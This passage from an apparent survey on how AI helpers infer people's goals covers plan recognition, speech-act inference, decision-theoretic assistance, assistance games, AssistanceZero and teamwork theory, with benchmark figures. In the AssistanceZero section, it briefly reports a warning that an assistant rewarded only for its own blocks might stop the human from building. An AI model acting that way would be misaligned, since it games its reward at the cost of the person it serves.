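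A shared first step can even favour the wrong goal. Ramírez and Geffner consider an agent that can move only horizontally or vertically and starts by going up. One possible goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. Going up is on a shortest path to all three. But an agent heading for the goal on the left could equally well have started by going left, while an agent heading for the goal directly above would have to go up. With equal priors, the method therefore ranks the goal directly above first, even if the agent is on an optimal path to one of the others. Ramírez and Geffner regard this as entirely reasonable, since the move is more likely given that goal.

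The probabilities are right, but a helper that acts at once on the top-ranked goal will sometimes pursue the wrong one. Designers can reduce the overlap between plans by changing the environment so that different goals require different actions sooner. In Ana's kitchen, it may be quickest for her to say whether she is making pancakes or cake.

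## Inferring intent from an instruction and its context

People who want help seldom state their whole plan. They ask for the part they want done and rely on the listener to infer the rest. When Ana asks, "Could you get the milk?", the helper learns one step of her plan, but not the goal, the other steps or how much milk she needs. A request is therefore both an instruction to carry out and evidence about the plan behind it, much as Ana taking flour from the cupboard is evidence about her plan.

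Castelfranchi and Falcone's *To Say and to Do* (1995) calls an action that someone mentions but has not yet performed a virtual action. The speaker may specify all, some or none of its details. For example, a request for a paper can leave open who is to hand it over. Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted office software to recognise when a worker had done what a colleague asked, which meant matching the virtual action with a real one. They assume that asking for a complex action amounts to asking for each of its steps, but only if there is just one way to break it down. Asking someone to make spaghetti with pesto then amounts to asking them to make the pesto, make the spaghetti and do the boiling. If Ana says "Get breakfast ready", her request can be broken down in more than one way, so two helpers could do quite different things and both have done what she asked.

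### What a request can leave open

Suppose Ana says, "Could you deal with the eggs?" The helper has at least five things to settle.

| What is open | Possible readings | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | Beat them, separate them or put them away | An empty bowl and a whisk on the counter |
| The object | The eggs on the counter or the ones in the fridge | Where Ana is looking |
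| The extent | Two eggs or all six | The recipe and the number of people eating |
| The reason | She needs them for the batter, or they are in her way | What she has been doing |
| The discretion granted | Whether the helper may use something else if the eggs are bad | Her explicit permission, or how she reacted last time |

Knowing the reason for an instruction often lets the helper infer much of what the instruction leaves out. If the helper knows that Ana is making pancakes for two, it can probably infer that she wants two eggs beaten. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an office example in which the right format for a report summary depends on whether the person is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project. They suggest that AI systems keep a record of each goal under seven questions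 (what, who, who else, when, where, why and how).

None of the seven covers how far the helper may depart from the request. That depends on permission, and a helper can know everything about the recipe without knowing whether Ana would mind oat milk.

### The plan behind a question

The classic account of how a listener gets from words to a plan comes from work at Toronto in the late 1970s. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, treat an utterance as an action that the speaker performs because it serves some goal. Their main example is a traveller who asks a station clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The clerk answers, "Yes, at 3:15." To get there, the clerk reasons roughly as follows:

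1. Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. Someone who asks whether a thing is true may well want it to be true, so the traveller wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk has to know the time in order to tell it, so the traveller wants the clerk to tell it.
4. Being told the time results in knowing it, so the traveller wants to know when the train leaves.

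Each step is plausible but not certain. At the second step, the clerk could equally infer that the traveller hopes the clerk doesn't know. Allen and Perrault therefore add rules of thumb that rate the possible readings. One rule lowers the rating of any reading in which the speaker is trying to achieve something she believes is already true. If the traveller already knows the clerk has the timetable, a literal question would be pointless, so the clerk should look for a further goal.

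The clerk then searches the reconstructed plan for obstacles, which are goals the speaker can't easily achieve without help, and tries to remove them. This is why a good reply may not answer the question as asked. In an example from Perrault, Allen and Cohen's *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence*, someone asks where the nearest service station is and is told "It's closed." The listener has inferred that the person wants to use the service station, so answering only "Two blocks east" would send them on a wasted trip.

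Expected goals also help an agent interpret sentence fragments. If a passenger says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", a clerk who assumes that people come to the station to board trains or to meet them can work out what the passenger needs.

*Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* (Israel and Sidner, 1981) points out that a speaker can state her goal without mentioning any action and expect a response that meets it.

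Allen and Perrault distinguish two ways the clerk could come to give the departure time. The traveller may have wanted only a yes or a no, and the clerk volunteers the time to be helpful. Or the traveller may have meant the clerk to go through the inference, which makes the question an indirect request for the time. If the clerk can't give the time, a simple answer is enough in the first case, but in the second the clerk should explain why. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, "3:15" is over-help on the first reading and literal help on the second. Where over-help begins therefore depends on what the client meant the helper to infer, which the words of the request don't settle.

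Even a correctly inferred goal can leave the division of labour unclear. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, describe a customer who asks a shop clerk where the steaks are. The clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has correctly inferred that the customer wants steaks, and has decided to fetch them, but the customer may have meant to fetch them herself.

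Perrault and Allen tested their account with a program that acted as a railway information clerk. It handled all the examples in their paper, though they chose this setting partly because conversations there are short and serve a limited set of goals.

### Combining words with actions

Seeing the speaker helps a listener interpret an instruction. If someone asks you to hold "that door", you can usually tell which door they mean from where they are heading. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that extends inverse planning to use what a person says as well as what they do.

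CLIPS starts from a model of a speaker who has a goal g and makes a joint plan π for herself and the helper. She carries out her own part and assumes the helper will do the rest. When she speaks, she looks a certain number of steps ahead in the plan and puts a few of the important actions into words. She leaves out most of the plan because long instructions are tiresome to give.

The helper runs this model backwards. Leaving out terms that don't affect the comparison between goals, the calculation is

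P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × P(actions | π) × P(words | π).

To find the last term, CLIPS considers every command c that the speaker could have drawn from the plan:

P(words | π) = Σ P(words | c) × P(c | π), summed over c.

A language model supplies P(words | c), the probability that someone with that command in mind would phrase it in those words.

Suppose Ana has taken out flour, eggs and sugar, and the helper gives cake a probability of 0.64 and pancakes 0.36. She then says, "Could you get the pan?" Suppose she would say this with probability 0.4 if she were making pancakes, but only 0.1 if she were making a cake, because she would more often say "tin". Multiplying each goal's earlier probability by the probability of the request, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives pancakes 0.69 and cake 0.31. The helper now considers pancakes more likely than cake and infers that she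 probably means the frying pan.

Like Goldman, Geib and Miller's recogniser, CLIPS leaves the helper's own behaviour out of the evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a helper that has stood still might otherwise conclude that the person's goal needs no help.

CLIPS was tested on 30 problems in a grid world called Doors, Keys & Gems, where the person wants one of four gems and may need keys to reach it. It was also tested on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator. The grid problems were also shown to 100 people, who each judged 15 of them. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

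| Recogniser | Doors, Keys & Gems | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The same method, using words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The same method, using actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |
| GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images | 0.29 | not tested |

No recogniser could reach a score of 1, because the evidence in some problems fits several goals. Combining words with actions clearly improved both recognition and the assistance that followed. In the grid world, plans from the other methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as plans from the combined method. GPT-4V had no worked examples and saw only the last frame of each scene, and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its score doesn't show what language models can do now.

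The individual problems show that CLIPS can fill gaps about which object the person means and how many she needs. When she asked for "the red key" and there were three, CLIPS picked the one that fitted her route. In another problem, she asked for one red key but had two red doors in her way. A helper that followed the words literally brought one key, while CLIPS brought two. The number is also unstated in a VirtualHome problem where someone puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper has to infer that three of each are needed.

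However, the tests favor the method. The simulated person followed a joint plan, as the model assumes, and the true goal was always among those CLIPS considered. CLIPS also examines every combination of goal, plan and command, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge will not work when there are too many. And a helper in these games is allowed to fetch any key or open any door without being asked, so the results don't show whether CLIPS could judge how much discretion a request grants.

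### Inferring intent without a list of goals

Given a description of the scene and the request, a language model can infer a goal without a predefined list, including a goal that no designer thought of. This removes one of the main limits on the methods above. However, a language model that only writes down its interpretation doesn't indicate how uncertain that interpretation is, whereas CLIPS reports a probability for every goal.

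Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested how well language models infer intent from an instruction and its context. They adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids and wrote 20 scenarios: eight with clear instructions, six with incomplete ones and six with ambiguous ones. The 52 human participants each did ten scenarios. Their agent, Tomcat, ran on three language models with two prompts. One prompt contained two problem walkthroughs and closely matched what the participants received. The other contained seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, plus extra rules, including one to infer which gem the person wanted.

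Intent accuracy is the share of answers that matched the person's goal. A plan counted as optimal if its actions, including the person's own next steps, were in the correct sequence.

| Who answered | Intent accuracy | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 80% | 71% |
| GPT-4o, two walkthroughs | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, seven worked examples | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two walkthroughs | 60% | 55% |
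| DeepSeek-R1, seven worked examples | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B, two walkthroughs | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-3-27B, seven worked examples | 30% | 30% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as people when the models were given worked examples, but the human participants didn't have those examples. With nearly the same information as the participants, GPT-4o identified the goal in half the scenarios, compared with four out of five for people. All three models are now well behind the best, and each ran on only 20 scenarios, so a single scenario changes a score by five percentage points.

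The gap between goal accuracy and plan optimality is more lasting evidence, because it separates understanding a person from helping her well. With two walkthroughs, GPT-4o got the goal right in ten scenarios and produced an optimal plan in five, so in at least five it identified the goal without planning optimally. DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of mistake when the person asked for "a red key for this door" but needed two. It fetched the nearest key and wrongly reported that walls blocked the way to the other. It had evidently recognized that a second key mattered but misread the map. An observer who saw only one key arrive might think the helper had taken the request too literally.

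Some participants also chose the right key or door but lost marks for leaving out what the person would do next. These omissions may reflect incomplete write-ups as much as poor planning.

People made recognition errors too. In the hardest scenario, the person walked towards a blue key and asked the helper to get "the red key". There were two red keys, one behind a locked blue door. The person's movement suggested that she would unlock the blue door herself and wanted the accessible red key for a second door, but only 56% of participants identified her goal, and some tried to get the red key behind the blue door.

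The models were also poor at telling clear instructions from unclear ones when Saad and colleagues asked them to label each instruction. From the reported scores, GPT-4o with two walkthroughs must have labelled all 20 as unclear, so its labels could not show which ones needed more thought. With the worked examples, it still mislabelled five of the eight clear ones.

### Requests that rest on a false belief

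In all these grid problems, the person knows the layout, so her request is at least a sensible part of her plan. Real clients can be wrong about the situation, which is why Pollack's *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors and Observers* models the actor's beliefs separately from the observer's.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested language models on requests of this kind. In one example, a programmer sees a missing-module error and asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error. The request precisely specifies the operation and the object, but both are wrong for the programmer's goal.

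The benchmark has 390 cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. A language model wrote the scenarios, and another model marked the answers against a checklist. Ruan and colleagues compared two ways of asking a model for help. In one, the model received the person's observation and request and had to assist. In the other, it first had to infer what the person believed and what sort of person she was, then use those inferences in its solution.

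The explicit inference step raised the solution score in 22 of 24 combinations of model and subject. GPT-5.6-Sol gained the most, rising from an average of 24.4% of the checklist to 37.5%. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 19.6% to 31.2%. The score fell for Claude Sonnet 5 on preferences and, by a fraction of a point, for the small Qwen3.5-9B on software.

The gain doesn't seem to come just from longer reasoning. When Ruan and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6-Sol to reason step by step, without mentioning the person's beliefs, it scored 26.0%, barely above its score without that prompt. But every case in BASIS contains a false belief, so telling the model to consider what the person believes also gives it a hint. The benchmark doesn't measure how often that instruction would lead a model to "correct" someone who was right.

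A further test suggests that this risk is real. Ruan and colleagues gave models descriptions of beliefs and personal traits taken from unrelated cases, and every model they tested had a lower average solution score than its baseline with no description.

Additional evidence about the person helped more than the inference step did. GPT-5.6-Sol's average solution score rose from 37.5% to 68.4% with ten turns of earlier interaction. These histories were synthetic, and the screening favoured ones that pointed to the person's belief, so real conversations may be less informative.

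Ruan and colleagues had software experts review 100 real coding sessions. The experts judged the opening instruction incomplete, incorrect or both in 47 sessions. The agent noticed the problem and acted on it in nine of those. The sample included only sessions with more than eight turns, so it may have left out many simple requests that went smoothly.

### Past evidence and future goals

The experimenters in these studies knew the right answer because they had chosen the goal. Outside the laboratory, the correct inference is harder to establish. Molinaro and colleagues argue that much of the evidence available to an AI system at work is retrospective, such as documents someone has written, meetings she has attended, and messages she has sent. Her goals concern what she wants to bring about, so a system can explain everything she has done and still be wrong about what she wants next. For example,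 ten Saturdays of pancakes explain the state of Ana's recipe book well, but she may want something else today.

This argument is strongest for long-term goals that a system infers from stored records. It applies less to a new request, which is unusually valuable evidence because it concerns something the person wants to happen next. Even so, the purpose behind the request may lie well beyond anything the helper has seen.

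Molinaro and colleagues call self-reported goals an imperfect reference, since people's objectives may be incomplete, may change and may become clear only on reflection. They cite a 2008 study by Bond, Carlson and Keeney, in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. When a recogniser's answer differs from a person's stated goal, the recogniser could be wrong or could have detected an objective the person left out, and comparing the two won't show which.

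People sometimes give instructions before they have settled on a plan. Ana may ask for the flour and eggs before she has decided between pancakes and cake. A helper that then gives pancakes a probability of 0.6 might be predicting her choice quite well, but it can't be recognising an intention in Bratman's sense, because she hasn't formed one.

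## Deciding how much to help when the goal is uncertain

When a helper is unsure of a person's goal, its best action depends on how likely each goal is and how much the person would gain or lose in each case. After seeing Ana take flour, eggs and sugar out of the cupboard, the helper in her kitchen gives cake a probability of 0.64. It could turn on the oven, which would save Ana time if she were baking and waste electricity if she weren't. It could also ask her what she is making, or leave the oven alone and watch what she does next.

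### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied this rule to software that offers unrequested help. For one possible goal and one helpful action, there are four outcomes, because the person has the goal or doesn't, and the helper acts or doesn't.

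Let p be the probability that the person has the goal. Let B be how much better acting is than not acting if she has it, and C how much worse acting is if she doesn't. The helper should act when p is above the threshold

p* = C / (B + C).

Suppose the right help has a value of 5 to Ana, the wrong help has a value of −4 and doing nothing has a value of 0. If p is the probability that she is making a cake, the expected value of turning on the oven is 5p − 4(1 − p), or 9p − 4. Turning it on is therefore better than doing nothing when p is above 4/9, or about 0.44.

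Now suppose the helper can ask Ana what she is making. Asking interrupts her, which subtracts 1 from the value of helping, but her answer always reveals the goal. The helper can then turn on the oven for a cake or get out the frying pan for pancakes, so asking is worth 5 − 1 = 4 either way. Acting without asking is better only if 9p − 4 is more than 4, which requires a probability above 8/9 (about 0.89). At 0.64, turning on the oven has an expected value of only 1.76, so the helper should ask.

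In this example, asking always beats doing nothing, because the helper can do something useful under either goal. Horvitz considers a service that is useful for only one goal, like a kitchen helper that can only work the oven. If Ana says she isn't baking, this helper can't help, so asking is worth only 5p − 1. It should do nothing when p is below 1/5, ask when p is between 1/5 and 3/4, and act when p is above 3/4. If it watches Ana do three tidying jobs while her batter rests, and the probability of cake falls to 0.18, it should do nothing.

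Horvitz built these thresholds into LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's Outlook email software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Users could set the two thresholds themselves.

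LookOut could also give less help. If it couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help when the goal is uncertain, because a small correct step saves the user from undoing a larger wrong one.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help is then more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse. How much a question would disturb the user also matters. If Ana is on the phone and interrupting her with a question has a disutility of 4, asking has a net value of only 1, and a helper that gives cake a probability of 0.64 does better to turn on the oven.

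All these values are measured against what the person could do alone. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (2021) formally requires that a joint plan have a lower cost for the person than her best plan without help to count as assistance. The assistant in *More Than Irrational* (2025) is penalized for every hint it gives but not for staying quiet, so a hint has to be useful enough to justify the interruption.

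### The cost of overconfidence

A helper is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.64 happen about 64% of the time. The overconfident helper, which counted each piece of evidence three times, gave cake a probability of 0.94. Ana is making pancakes, so both helpers rank the wrong goal first. Their next step depends on whether they can ask her what she is making.

| Helper | If it can ask | If it cannot ask |
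|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated (cake 0.64) | Asks, and gets out the frying pan | Turns on the oven |
| Overconfident (cake 0.94) | Turns on the oven | Turns on the oven |

The recognition error is harmless in only one of the four cases, where the helper estimates its own uncertainty correctly and can ask. The overconfident helper can also ask, but it turns on the oven instead because it estimates that doing so is worth 4.46, slightly more than the 4 from asking. Over many mornings with the same evidence, turning on the oven would actually be worth an average of 1.76.

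When neither helper can ask, better calibration doesn't change the decision, because both probabilities are above 4/9. It would if mistakes did more harm. Suppose there is a plastic tray in the oven, so turning it on by mistake means a loss of 10. The threshold for acting rather than doing nothing rises to 2/3. The well-calibrated helper now leaves the oven off, while the overconfident one turns it on and melts the tray. The overconfident helper would do this even if it could ask, because its probability is above 14/15 (about 0.93), the threshold for acting rather than asking.

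### Waiting for more evidence

A helper that does nothing now can still help later, when it knows more. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, extend the expected-value rule to a series of decisions. In their model, called a hidden-goal Markov decision process, the person and the helper take turns. The helper sees the situation and everything the person does, but not her goal. After each of her actions, it updates the probability of every goal and scores each action a that it could take:

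H(a) = Σ P(g | observations) × Q(a, g), summed over the goals g.

Q(a, g) is the value of taking action a now if the goal is g, assuming the helper gives the best possible help for that goal afterwards. Doing nothing is one of the available actions.

Finding the exact best strategy is very hard in general, even when every action has a predictable result. Fern and colleagues argue that a simple rule often works well because people's first few actions tend to reveal their goals. They prove that a simple strategy misses few opportunities compared with a helper that knows the goal, in a restricted setting where help never does harm and the person always uses good help. The number missed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible goals.

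However, the formula scores every action as if the helper will know the goal by its next turn, so asking a question scores no better than waiting. If Ana spends the next ten minutes on chores that reveal nothing about her goal, the helper may keep waiting when one question would have identified it. Fern and colleagues note that their model could include questions if the helper looked a little further ahead, but they didn't test this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the same approximation in CLIPS, which chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals and plans it has inferred.

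Fern and colleagues tested their approach with 12 computer science graduate students in two computer games. In one, the player crossed a grid to collect an object and had to open a door at every step, while the helper tried to open the right door before the player did. Opening a wrong door was no worse than doing nothing, so C and the threshold were both zero and the helper always acted. It reduced the number of actions players needed by slightly more than half. Opening doors at random would have saved 25% of the actions, and a helper that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

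The other game was a kitchen with eight recipes. The helper could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake, but Fern and colleagues didn't let it pour anything into the bowl, because pouring is irreversible. They compared two ways of estimating an action's value. With one, the helper tended to wait until a single recipe was much more likely than the others, and it saved an average of 54% of the player's actions. With the other, it assumed that it would help once and the player would do everything else. Ignoring later help made waiting less attractive, so the helper acted sooner and saved 64%. These savings are relative to the fewest actions a player would need alone, so they may understate the benefit to people who play less efficiently.

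Acting sooner improved results in a game where the helper couldn't make its worst mistakes, but it might not in a real kitchen, where a helper can overcook food as easily as fetch it.

The timing of help can matter even when the goal is clear. Horvitz measured how long people looked at an email before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore adjusted how long it waited before offering help to the length of the message.

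A person's false belief may not call for immediate help either. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot in a simulated home intervenes only when somebody needs it. In one scenario, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent until his mistake stops him from finding the apple, and then take the apple out of the fridge for him. The best system achieved a precise-intervention rate of 36.63% and a task accuracy of 14.36%. Vision-language models that decided directly from what they saw scored below 12.05% and 3.80% on these measures.

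### Help that suits several goals

A helper doesn't always have to know the goal, because some actions are useful for several goals. The probability that Ana is making either pancakes or a cake is 0.99, and both need a mixing bowl. Suppose fetching the bowl has a value of 2 if Ana needs it and −1 if she doesn't. Its expected value is about 1.97, which is higher than the oven's 1.76, even though the oven would be worth more than twice as much as the bowl if the helper guessed right. The helper can also fetch the bowl while it waits for more evidence about the oven.

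Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a household helper that looks for such opportunities. NOPA stands for Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. If the person does something else, the helper discards that prediction. It then considers small subgoals, such as "the plate is on the table", and gives each subgoal e the value

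V(e) = w₁ × p(e) × (time saved) − w₂ × (helper's effort) − w₃ × (added disturbance).

Here p(e) is the share of the remaining predictions in which the subgoal appears, along the way or at the end. The time saved is the number of steps the person would need to reach the subgoal minus the number the helper would need, or zero if the helper is slower. The disturbance term measures how much the action would change the home from its original state. The three weights are constants.

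This formula also implies a threshold. Puig and colleagues set the first two weights to 1. If the person would need 30 steps to reach a subgoal, the helper would need 10, and helping adds no disturbance, the value is 20p(e) − 10. The subgoal is then worth pursuing only if it appears in more than half of the predictions.

In one example, the person has picked up two forks, so the helper infers that she is setting a table for two. It doesn't know whether she will use the kitchen table or the coffee table, so it hands her two plates, which she needs in either case and can put in the right place herself. The disturbance term makes the helper put back a third fork if it has picked one up and then learns that nobody needs it.

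Puig and colleagues tested the helper on 100 simulated episodes of household tasks, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge, with 661 possible goals. NOPA sped up the tasks more than any other method that wasn't told the goal, including one that always pursued the most likely goal. Another of these methods ignored what the person had done and chose the most common subgoal across randomly sampled goals, which gave little speedup. The helper therefore needs to work out which goals are plausible as well as choose actions that suit many of them.

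When Puig and colleagues removed the incentive to put things back, the helper was only marginally slower, but it made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home. Measuring speed alone would have missed most of this effect. The methods ranked in the same order in a further test with ten human participants.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an extreme case, in which the person says nothing at first and later reveals everything she wants all at once. Until then, the best strategy balances making progress on what she probably wants against staying able to pursue whatever else she might turn out to want. A helper using this strategy in Ana's kitchen would wash the bowl but wouldn't use up the last eggs.

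### Assistance games

In the models so far, the person behaves as she would if the helper weren't trying to understand her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats her as a second decision-maker who can make her goal easier to infer. It models the interaction as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the situation s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and learns more about it as the game proceeds.

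The robot shares the human's reward without copying her desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that sees someone wanting coffee in the morning should try to get her coffee, not want coffee itself. This is close to adoption in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, where the helper has a goal only because the other agent has it.

The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history of the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current situation and its probabilities for θ, and the human's choices depend only on these and the human's own knowledge of θ. But finding such a pair assumes that the two can agree on their strategies in advance, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

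Because both players benefit when the robot understands the goal, the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

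Ana might similarly take out the frying pan before she needs it, just to show the helper what she is making. A helper that expects only efficient actions could misread this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a block-building task in which a robot loses confidence in its interpretation of a person's actions, and notes that such a robot would typically do nothing.

An assistance game has a goal but no delegated task, so the basic model doesn't distinguish what the human handed over from what she meant to do herself. In this model, if turning on the oven raises her reward, the robot should do it whether or not she asked. A designer who wants the robot to respect the limits of a request has to include those limits in the reward or restrict the robot's actions.

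### An assistant for Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation required by an exponential factor, which made somewhat larger games feasible. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, handled a much larger game, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

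The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Only the human can see the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one. If the assistant considers only the immediate reward, it should place a block when it is more than 50% sure that the block is right. The assistant needs little knowledge of the goal for some tasks, such as digging out a foundation after the human has marked its outline, but much more for adding decorations.

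Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong because it had so little information about the house, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two problems that PPO had to solve at once. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions. The table shows results with a simulated human on houses not used in training.

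| Assistant | Share of house completed | Human's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

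They also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that had learned to predict human builders and then to imitate an expert helper, much as developers train chatbots on example answers. A more realistic simulated human needed 245 building actions alone, 241 with the imitating assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. Assistants trained with simulated humans that built almost perfectly did worst, probably because real people don't build that way.

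Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

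This is good evidence that a helper can be useful without ever being certain of the goal. But the assistant could only move, build, remove blocks or do nothing, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would ask at the right times. Mistakes were also easy to fix, since anyone could remove a wrong block.

### Working with a proactive robot

Even accurate help can be a burden if the person has to keep track of what the helper is doing. Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues (2015), in *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming*, tested this in a simulated search and rescue mission. Sixteen volunteers each controlled one robot remotely and worked with another, autonomous robot called Mary. Each volunteer and Mary had to find two casualties, one critically injured, and take them and two medical kits to treatment rooms. The volunteer treated each casualty by solving puzzles.

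Half of the volunteers worked with a version of Mary that inferred their current goal from camera observations, using Ramírez and Geffner's method, and adjusted its own goal to fit. The other half worked with a version that adjusted its goal only when volunteers reported theirs. Because both versions adapted, the experiment isolates the effect of inferring goals.

Teams with the proactive Mary finished the whole mission significantly faster, but they did not treat the critically injured casualty significantly faster, perhaps because people were already good at prioritizing that casualty. Volunteers with the proactive Mary also reported their goals to it less often, scored better on the puzzles and liked it more as a teammate.

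With only eight people in each group, the experiment can't settle the effect on mental workload. Volunteers reported a higher workload with the proactive Mary, but the difference was not significant and could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues read too much into this difference when they treat it as support for their prediction that proactive help would increase workload. The better puzzle scores suggest that it reduced workload, since volunteers who spent less time reporting their goals may have had more attention for the puzzles.

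It also provides little evidence about wrong guesses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a volunteer could confuse Mary by sending the remote-controlled robot to a treatment room carrying nothing, or by delivering medical kits before finding anyone to treat, but not all of these situations occurred during the experiment.

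## Teammates that infer one another's tasks

In the cases so far, one agent has had a goal and another has tried to help. In a team, every member observes the others. Suppose Ana and her flatmate Ben are making breakfast. They need to mix the batter and make the coffee, but they haven't discussed who will do which. The best choice for each of them depends on what the other is about to do.

### Why two separate plans are not a shared plan

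Teammates can fail to work together even when each intends to do a share of the work and knows that the other intends the same. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates this with two drivers. Driver A is to lead driver B until B knows the route home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If B pulls over with car trouble, A may wrongly conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Or B may see A make a turn, wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead, and make other plans. Either misreading can break up the convoy, though both drivers mean well. Even if neither misreads the other, B may be afraid to pull over in case A misreads it.

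Levesque and colleagues argue that acting together requires a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that:

- they have not achieved the goal yet;
- both of them want to achieve it;
- each will keep working towards it or, on privately discovering that it is achieved or impossible, will try to make this known to the other.

In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) define a joint intention as a joint commitment to perform an action together while mutually believing, throughout, that they are doing it. They contrast this with ordinary traffic, where signs and rules coordinate the drivers but nobody is acting as a team. The commitment lasts until the agents mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that their reason for pursuing it is gone. If B is following A in a convoy and realises that he knows the way, he has to signal before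 he turns off. Until A knows whether B has abandoned the convoy, he can't abandon it himself on suspicion alone.

*Collaborative plans for complex group action*, by Grosz and Kraus (1996), describes what the members of a team must believe and intend about the plan itself. In their example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. To have what Grosz and Kraus call a SharedPlan, they need:

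- a mutual belief about how to make the dinner, which can be incomplete;
- an intention, on each side, that the dinner get made and that the other person succeed with their part;
- a plan for each part, held by whoever is responsible for it.

Kate intends to make the appetizer and intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. Her second intention gives her a reason to help him and to leave him the pan he needs, though it doesn't directly commit her to cooking any of the lasagna. If she and Dan had only their own plans, each plan could be sound and both could still require the only pan at seven o'clock. They need to look for conflicts like this and discuss any they find, but they don't need to know every detail of each other's plans.

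Both theories describe what teammates should believe without explaining how they come to believe it. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the right mutual belief, and say that their account gives no test for recognising a true commitment. If Ana thinks she and Ben have a joint commitment but Ben has doubts about her, they don't have one.

### Dividing the work without talking

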